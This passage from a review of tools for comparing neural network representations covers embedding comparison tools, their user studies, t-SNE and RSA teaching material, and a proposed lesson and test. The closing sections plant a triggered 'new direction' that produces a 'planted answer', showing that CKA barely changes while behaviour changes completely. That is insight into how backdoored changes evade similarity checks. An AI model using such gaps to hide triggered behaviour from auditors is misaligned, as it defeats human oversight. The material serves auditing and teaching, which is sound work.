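In one case study, a researcher took a public set of English word vectors and trained them further as part of a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Before this training, the closest neighbours of "bore" included "carrying" and "containing". Afterwards they included "boredom", "boring" and "dull".

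An average over all words would barely reflect this change. In a made-up example, "bore" keeps only 2 of its 50 neighbours, so its score is 2/98, or 0.02. The other 9,999 words in the vocabulary each keep 45, for a score of 45/55, or 0.82. If "bore" had also kept 45, the average would be only 0.00008 higher.

The tool opens with two columns, one listing the words whose neighbours changed most and the other listing those whose neighbours changed least, so the user doesn't have to guess which words to look up. In the case study, the researcher noticed that "generous" had unexpectedly moved towards negative words. The shift came from the training data, in which reviewers had written that two stars out of ten was being generous.

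The case study does not include a null comparison, such as retraining with another random seed to show how many neighbours a word usually loses by chance. The method also assumes each word has a single vector. A current language model computes a different activation for "bore" in every sentence, so the items compared have to be words in context or whole texts.

A score for each item can also miss a change that affects a whole group. Suppose the medical chatbot has 60 phrases for urgent symptoms, and fine-tuning moves them all from near "ambulance" to near "home remedies" without changing their distances from one another. With $k = 50$, each phrase's nearest neighbours are all in the group both before and after fine-tuning, so every phrase scores 1 and appears in the column for agreement. With $k = 100$, 59 of each phrase's neighbours stay the same and 41 are replaced, so the score falls to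 59/141, or 0.42. The tool has a slider for $k$, and a reviewer should try several values before concluding that an item is stable.

### Showing every item at once

*embComp* (Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues, 2019) shows how many neighbours each item keeps, for all items and not just those at the extremes. Each column of its main overview stands for a neighbourhood size, and each box in a column for a number of shared neighbours, from none at the bottom to all at the top. The colour of a box shows how many items it contains, and clicking on the box selects them.

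This view emphasises the most common result, whether agreement or difference. Heimerl and colleagues compared representations of 1,477 research papers based on their abstracts with representations based on their full texts. Most of the colour was at the bottom, because only 29 papers had the same nearest neighbour in both. Rare cases stay visible because only empty boxes are grey.

An item can lose its nearest neighbours without moving far. If 100 words are almost equally close to "fever", a tiny shift can replace all ten of its nearest neighbours. A second overview, called spread, therefore shows how far down the new ranking an item's old neighbours have fallen. If the furthest is now 40th, the shift may be small, but if it has fallen out of the first 100, at least one old neighbour is no longer close.

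A real difference between two models still needs an explanation. In one example, Heimerl and colleagues compared word vectors trained on books from 1475 to 1700 with others trained on Wikipedia. In the vectors from the old books, "parent" was close to "child" and "mother", while in those from Wikipedia it was close to "subsidiary" and "ownership". They attribute this more to a bias in Wikipedia's text than to a change in the word's meaning.

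### Animated and aligned maps

A scatter plot can show groups of items as well as single ones. *Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) draws a two-dimensional map for each model and animates the points from their positions in one map to those in the other. The tool opens with a single map. When the user picks a second map for comparison, a line marks each point's path. The lines are wider and darker for points that lost more of their neighbours, so the comparison emphasises differences.

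The tool also suggests groups that changed in a similar way. For two items $x$ and $y$, it computes

$$d(x,y) = \tfrac12\big[J(G_x, G_y) + J(L_x, L_y)\big],$$

where $G_x$ is the set of neighbours that $x$ gained, $L_x$ is the set it lost, and $J$ is one minus the share that two sets have in common. Items with a small $d$ end up in the same group. With the tool's default of 100 neighbours, the 60 symptom phrases would all lose roughly the same 41 neighbours and gain roughly the same new ones, so they would probably appear as one suggestion.

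A language researcher used these suggestions to compare a BERT model with a version fine-tuned on a collection of common-sense facts. One suggested group contained musical instruments. The lines showed less common instruments, such as "bagpipe" and "piccolo", moving into the group after fine-tuning.

*Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) presents a tool for viewing two image classifiers side by side. The tool reduces each layer's activations to 15 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep nearby points together. It then rotates one result to match the other as closely as possible, using the same kind of rotation as Procrustes distance, and shows both as slowly turning clouds of points.

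With this alignment, users first see where the models agree. In a comparison of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, a pair of layers had a similarity of 0.810, and dogs, food and vehicles appeared in matching places. Li and Scheidegger then filtered the points in one region and found that GoogLeNet grouped electronics, buildings and clothing together, while ResNet-50 spread them out. The similarity score did not reveal this cluster, and a user who only checked that the main landmarks matched could have missed it.

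### Movement that is not in the model

Maps like these can show movement when nothing in the models has changed. Four points can all be the same distance apart in three or more dimensions, but not on a flat map, so the projection has to misplace at least one. Which point it misplaces may depend on the random start, so two maps of identical activations can differ.

In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, one participant saw a large cluster of wine data move from one side of the map to the other between two projections of the same data, and blamed UMAP's random initialisation. Another participant made five maps of one model's activations on 1,500 mammogram patches and looked for groups that stayed together in all five. This is a null comparison for the projection, and a reviewer could do the same for each of two models before interpreting a difference between their maps.

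Projections can also place unrelated items together. Heimerl and colleagues compared the original representation of a set of documents with a flat map made by t-SNE, another common projection method. They selected 28 documents that kept only 7 of their 50 nearest neighbours in the map. Some of these appeared beside clusters made up mostly of documents that had not originally been their neighbours.

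More dimensions help, but people still have to view the result on a flat screen. Li and Scheidegger show this with a Klein bottle, a closed surface that fits into four dimensions but not into three without crossing itself. UMAP tore the surface in three dimensions and kept it whole in four, but every three-dimensional view of the four-dimensional result showed a crossing that doesn't exist in four dimensions. Their tool continuously rotates the point cloud so that users can see which overlaps disappear from another angle.

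The Embedding Comparator avoids random differences by using principal component analysis, which always gives the same picture for the same data. But its maps show only the two directions with the most variance, so, like CKA, they can hide a weak new direction.

Aligning two maps can also create or hide movement. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 points move 10 units to the right and the rest stay still. Procrustes alignment, which minimises the total squared distance between matching points, can reduce that distance by shifting the whole second map one unit to the left. The 100 points then appear to have moved 9 units to the right, and the other 900 one unit to the left. If the user aligns the maps on the 100 points instead, those points appear fixed and the rest appear to move 10 units to the left. *Emblaze* lets users choose which points to align on, so they can test whether an apparent movement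 depends on that choice.

Some people who compare representations for their work distrust projection and alignment methods. Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who do this work before designing their tool. One had stopped using t-SNE because it could be adjusted until it showed the desired result. Another was reluctant to use Procrustes again because it was hard to tell whether a pattern came from the data or from the alignment.

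### Aligned graphs in TopoAlign

Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAlign*, a tool from May 2026, replace the cloud of points with a graph. For language models, they sort the activations by length, divide the range into 50 overlapping intervals, and cluster the activations within each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if they share an item. The tool does this for both models and then arranges the two graphs together, minimising

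$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_A + \mathcal L_B + \lambda\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first two terms keep each graph readable. The last term pulls node $i$ of one graph towards node $j$ of the other if they contain some of the same items. Here $p_i$ is a node's position, $w_{ij}$ is the share of items that the two nodes have in common, and the user sets $\lambda$ with a slider. The tool then separates the graphs and displays them side by side.

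The last term can make a real shift look smaller. In a simplified case, one node is fixed at position 0 and its counterpart would sit at 10 in its own graph, with a penalty of $(p-10)^2$ for moving to position $p$. Adding $\lambda w p^2$ moves the counterpart's best position to $10/(1+\lambda w)$. If the nodes share half their items ($w = 0.5$), raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduces the apparent distance from 10 to 6.7, although neither model has changed.

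Matching regions are darker when they share more items, so the shading also emphasises agreement. To look for differences, the user can filter the matches for clusters in one graph that split into several in the other, merge into one, or have no counterpart.

Yan and colleagues used these patterns to follow a BERT model as it learned to classify the roles of words, mostly prepositions. After two passes through the training data, one cluster mixed two uses of "like", and the model classified 64.5% of the items in that cluster correctly. After six passes, the two uses had separate clusters, and the model classified every item in both correctly. The model's average accuracy would not show where this improvement occurred.

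However, some patterns depend on the tool's settings, so the same activations can produce different numbers of splits. With the default weights, the tool divided a single cluster from the earlier model into seven matched regions. When the researchers gave more weight to the lines within that model's graph, the seven regions became one.

A missing cluster is also weak evidence that a model lacks a feature. In another case study, Yan and colleagues compared how CLIP represents pictures and their captions. A cluster of bus pictures had no counterpart among the captions, although each caption was close to its own picture. The captions mentioned different details, so they were too scattered to form a cluster. Yan and colleagues also found a cluster in BERT that was missing from a much smaller version of it. They interpret this as a feature the small model had not learned, but the small model may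 have represented the feature without forming a cluster.

### Comparing predictions word by word

*LMdiff* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) compares two language models' predictions rather than their internals, showing how their probabilities differ at each token of a text. To help users find differences, it also searches large collections of text for the phrases most worth inspecting.

If fine-tuning made the medical chatbot much less likely to write "ambulance" at one point in a long answer, the display would show a large drop at that token, even though the average over the answer would barely change. But the largest differences are not necessarily important. When Kempf and colleagues searched for the tokens on which two models differed most, they mainly found formatting.

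*LLMbench* (2026), a newer tool designed for humanities scholars, shows two models' answers to the same prompt side by side. Users can annotate the answers and inspect the probability of each token. In the main view, readers have to make the comparison themselves, so what they notice may depend on what they were already looking for. Neither tool can show an internal change that doesn't affect the predictions on the chosen text.

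### What the user studies measured

Researchers tested four of these tools with users:

| Tool | Participants | What they did | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Comparator | 15 people with experience of embeddings | Compared word vectors from two periods, with the tool and in a programming notebook | Number of insights and theories, and time to the first insight |
| embComp | 3 language experts | Directed an analysis while the researchers operated the tool | Comments and findings |
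| Emblaze | 3 machine-learning researchers | Explored their own data for 2 to 2.5 hours | Comments and actions |
| TopoAlign | 5 deep-learning researchers | Explored a prepared example for 30 minutes after a tutorial | Comments |

Only the first of these studies compared its tool with another way of working. The 15 participants examined word vectors for English books from 1800–1810 and 1990–2000. About half started with the Embedding Comparator and the rest with the notebook. They reported an average of 10.7 insights with the Embedding Comparator and 4.1 with the notebook, and reached their first insight after about 1 minute 16 seconds with the Comparator and 8 minutes 13 seconds with the notebook.

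The notebook had code for drawing maps and listing a word's neighbours, but not for ranking words by how much they had changed. Nine participants thought of words that might differ and looked them up one by one. The study therefore gives good evidence that a ranked list is faster than guessing, although a plain printed list might have given much of the same speedup.

In this study, an insight was any statement that an item or group was similar or different in a meaningful way. The researchers counted these statements from recordings and did not check them against a list of known changes. Seven participants used the tool to notice that "aids" had changed from meaning "help" to meaning the disease, which is a real change. But the study does not measure how many real changes participants missed or how many of their insights were wrong.

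The other three studies did not measure this either. The experts who tried embComp could interpret its displays with the researchers' help, but two said the overviews took time to learn. All three Emblaze users found its suggested groups useful, but the coloured stripes meant to show how much a group varied between maps confused them at first. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that their users had no similar tool to compare Emblaze with and that the case studies are not a full evaluation.

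In the TopoAlign study, all five participants found the aligned layout helpful for locating matching regions. Despite a 15-minute tutorial, one at first assumed that clusters whose nodes were close together were similar. Another wanted a numerical measure of alignment and suggested comparing models before and after fine-tuning to learn why performance dropped on particular categories. Only one participant worked with the example of a model during training. The other four compared CLIP's images with its captions, so the study provides little evidence of how well people can use the tool to find what fine-tuning changed.

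Studies this small can uncover problems with a display. If 30% of users would misread it in a certain way, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five participants will. But five participants are too few to estimate how common the problem is, since one misreading among them is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 70%.

To test whether a tool helps people detect changes, researchers could give participants a model organism with a known change, along with the original model, and record how many find the change. They could also give participants two models that differ only in random seed and count how many changes participants report anyway. A tool that produced more insights on both pairs would be faster to use, but not necessarily more reliable.

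## Teaching people what a comparison cannot show

One of the five people who tried TopoAlign misread its layout at first, even after a 15-minute tutorial. A written warning may not prevent such mistakes, because users have to remember it while looking at a convincing picture. Some teaching material instead lets learners change the data or the settings and see when a method goes wrong.

### Two digit classifiers in a notebook

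Neuromatch Academy, which produces online courses in neuroscience and AI, teaches RSA through notebooks that combine text with code. In *Tutorial 1*, Taylor and Ying give learners two small networks that recognise handwritten digits and have the same architecture. One was trained on ordinary images and the other on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors.

Learners run 50 images, five of each digit, through both networks. For each layer, the notebook computes RSA's table of dissimilarities (here, one minus the correlation between two images' activations) and displays it as a coloured grid. Images of the same digit should form a block in the grid. On ordinary images, the two networks' tables are very similar. Learners then repeat the comparison with adversarial images. The ordinary network classifies 30 of these 50 images correctly, and the other network classifies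 49 correctly.

The exercise shows that two models can look alike on one set of inputs and behave very differently on another. Taylor and Ying use it instead to teach that a network generalises best to inputs similar to those it trained on. A teacher could add the lesson about comparison by asking learners, before they see any adversarial images, whether the two networks are interchangeable.

Two details of the code could mislead learners. According to the text, both networks classify the same adversarial images, but the code makes a separate set for each network, so a difference between the tables could come from the images, the networks or both. Running both networks on both sets would separate the two causes. The code also divides each table by its largest entry before colouring it, so halving every dissimilarity in one network would not change its picture.

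In a second exercise, learners use sliders to rate how far each of ten digits leans, from 1 (left) to 10 (right). A linear regression on the activations of one layer then predicts the lean of five new images. A coloured grid shows the dot product between the activations for each rated image and each new one. Learners can switch layers and watch the predictions change as they move the sliders.

Learners are supposed to discover that the ratings of similar images affect a prediction most, which is only roughly true. If two rated images have the same activations as a new one, each rating gets half the weight in the prediction, ignoring the regression's small penalty and constant term. With only one such image, its rating would get all the weight. A learner who moves one of the two sliders would therefore see half the effect that the grid suggests. The sliders also change only the ratings, so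 the exercise can't show how a similarity measure responds when a model changes.

The saved notebook on the course website stops with errors when it extracts the activations and when it starts the sliders, apparently because a software library has changed. Anyone who only reads the page will miss the interactive part.

In *Tutorial 3*, Bossio, Butkus and van den Bosch compare eight layers of an image classifier, AlexNet, with brain scans of eight people who looked at the same 90 photographs. Learners correlate AlexNet's dissimilarity tables with each person's. Each time learners rerun one step, the notebook resamples the eight people, so some appear twice and others not at all, and the scores change. Later steps resample the photographs, and then people and photographs together. A grey band marks the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the noise in the data.

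This teaches learners that a ranking of layers may depend on who was in the scanner and what they saw. But resampling cannot reveal a change that none of the inputs brings out. In the ten-direction example, if no text contains the deployment tag, the score is exactly 1 in every resample, so the error bar has zero length, which a learner could easily mistake for certainty.

Neuromatch's second tutorial from the same day also covers how each step of a network can remove information or change its format, and *(Bonus) Tutorial 4*, by Guo and Schütt, covers noise in measured distances. Neither *Tutorial 1* nor *Tutorial 3* lets learners introduce a change of known size and see whether the score changes.

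### Learning from misleading maps

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows what t-SNE does to simple data whose true shape the reader already knows. Its interactive diagrams let readers produce misleading maps themselves. The main setting is perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has.

| True data | What the map shows |
|---|---|
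| Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other | Two clusters of about the same size |
| Three clusters of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another | Correct spacing at perplexity 50, equal spacing at lower values |
| The same three clusters with 200 points each | Misleading spacing at every perplexity tried |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps at perplexity 2 |
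| Points along a knotted loop | Different shapes in repeated runs at perplexity 2, the same shape every time at 50 |

The random points work as a null comparison. Someone who mapped two sets of random points at perplexity 2 would probably find clumps in one with no counterpart in the other, and could mistake them for features that only one model has. Readers of the article can recognise the error because they know the points are random before they see the map. A lesson on model comparison could use the same approach.

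The t-SNE article may not have changed much about what researchers do. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Many used these methods for tasks they handle badly, such as judging the distance between clusters. The pattern was similar among papers published since 2016, when the t-SNE article appeared, and among those published since 2019, when a similar guide to UMAP came out.

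They also interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a clearer or more attractive picture, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. In a model comparison, adjusting the settings until a new cluster stands out can easily produce a false alarm.

Jeon and colleagues did not compare people who had read the article with people who had not, so none of this shows that the article fails to teach its readers. They also judged the papers mainly by the method each one used, because nearly all the papers left out the settings. Still, their results suggest that publishing a clear explanation is not enough to change a field's habits. They recommend live tutorials and software that warns users about settings that look wrong.

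### Liking a tool and learning from it

CNN Explainer, a browser tool from 2020, teaches beginners about convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers. It starts with an overview of the network and lets learners inspect individual steps of the calculation. Learners can watch the trained network classify a picture, but they cannot change the network and compare the two versions.

*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) compared CNN Explainer and five other tools with its own, which animates the training of a small network. Green pulses show signals moving forward, red pulses show errors moving back, and each weight changes only when the error signal arrives. Thirty-one graduate students who had already studied neural networks explored each of the seven tools for 5 to 7 minutes, without set tasks, then filled in a questionnaire. The paper describes a single session, but also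 says that two of the tools belonged to a separate phase of data collection.

The table gives average ratings for four of the tools.

| Tool | Usability (0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 81.0 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.8 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.5 | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| Netron | 59.8 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

NeuroViz's lead over TensorFlow Playground could easily be chance, but the evidence for its lead over CNN Explainer is stronger than the paper claims. Sharma and Rawassizadeh corrected for six comparisons twice, by multiplying each p-value by six and dividing the significance threshold by six. With only one of these corrections, NeuroViz's usability lead over CNN Explainer is significant. So are five of the six differences in workload, none of which the paper counts as significant.

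The study collected students' opinions but did not measure their learning. The students gave NeuroViz an average of 4.35 out of 5 for how well they had accomplished the task, although the researchers had not assigned them a task. Of the 26 who answered clearly, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. The students did not have to predict how a weight would change or find a mistake in an animation. Sharma and Rawassizadeh plan to study learning outcomes in future work.

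The study also treats higher trust as a success. A lesson on model comparison should instead make people trust a similarity score less when it can't detect the change they are looking for.

### Reading too much into the output

Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study of two tools that show how a model's inputs contribute to its predictions. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cited several studies with similar findings among practitioners and members of the public.

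Extra detail may make the problem worse. *“Trust Junk” Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) randomly showed people one of three explanations of a biased model that assessed candidates. The fullest version added charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates from the training data. As the title states, such additions led people to support the model without justification. Each group had only 27 or 28 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger.

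People's preferences can also be a poor guide to their performance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had help from an AI model. When the model was wrong, they did best in the conditions they least preferred and least trusted. In an evaluation of *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for visualising explanations, all three participants agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its prediction.

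These studies all concern explanations of a single model. The same problem probably affects comparisons, since a list of latents with readable labels can look authoritative even if most of the latents reflect no real change. But there appears to be no controlled study of whether any tool or lesson teaches people to tell shared structure from change. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites surveys that found most research on explaining AI puts technical performance ahead of users' understanding, which may be why.

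### A proposed lesson

Nobody has tested this proposed lesson. It would use the ten-direction example with a trigger that appears in one input out of a thousand. The learner would use a slider to set the strength of the new direction on those inputs. Three displays would show CKA, how well a linear map from model A predicts each of model B's directions, and how often model B gives the planted answer when the trigger is present.

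Suppose that a later layer gives this answer whenever the strength of the direction, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 5. The displays would then show:

| Strength | CKA | Share of the new direction predicted from A | Planted answers when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No new direction | 0% |
| 2 | 0.999999 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.99997 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0% | 100% |

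CKA barely changes even though the behaviour changes completely. The per-feature display already shows the new direction at strength 2, when that direction hardly affects the answers, so learners also see that a real change may not matter much.

Another control would remove the trigger from the inputs, so that neither CKA nor the per-feature display would show the change. A third would add harmless jitter, which can lower CKA more than the trigger does. The lesson should also include a case where the per-feature display is wrong, such as a comparison of two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds. Otherwise learners may conclude that the display is always right.

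Learners would have to predict what each display will show before it updates. Similarly, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people who use AI advice consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it.

### A proposed test

After the lesson, learners would judge 24 unseen pairs of real models. Twelve pairs would have a planted change, and the other 12 would be harmless fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed. The behaviour display would show only ordinary prompts, because a prompt containing the trigger would give away the answer. Some unchanged pairs should have low similarity scores and some changed pairs high ones, so that learners cannot succeed by reading the score alone. Some changes should be of a kind the lesson did not cover, such as an existing feature becoming weaker. For each pair, learners would decide whether there is a relevant change, describe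 it, and state their confidence from 50% to 100%.

Researchers should count misses and false alarms separately, because a lesson about limits might simply make people more cautious. A standard measure from psychology separates caution from skill:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of changed pairs a learner catches, $F$ is the share of unchanged pairs the learner wrongly flags, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose learners catch 80% and wrongly flag 60% before the lesson, then 50% and 28% after it. False alarms have fallen by more than half, but $d'$ is about 0.6 both times, so the learners are no better at telling the pairs apart.

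To score confidence, researchers could square the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then average over all pairs. Lower scores are better. Someone who is right 60% of the time would score 0.33 by always claiming to be 90% sure, and 0.24 by always claiming to be 60% sure.

A randomly assigned control group would spend the same time reading the same explanations as text with still pictures. If the interactive lesson lowers the false alarm rate from 40% to 25%, and people's true rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 30 learners per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A second test a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

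Real changes are much rarer in most audits than in this test, so a smaller share of flags would be correct in those audits. Researchers should explain this when they give learners their results, because a good score could otherwise make learners overconfident about real models.

The researchers could also ask learners to rate the lesson, and then check whether those who liked it most did best on the test.
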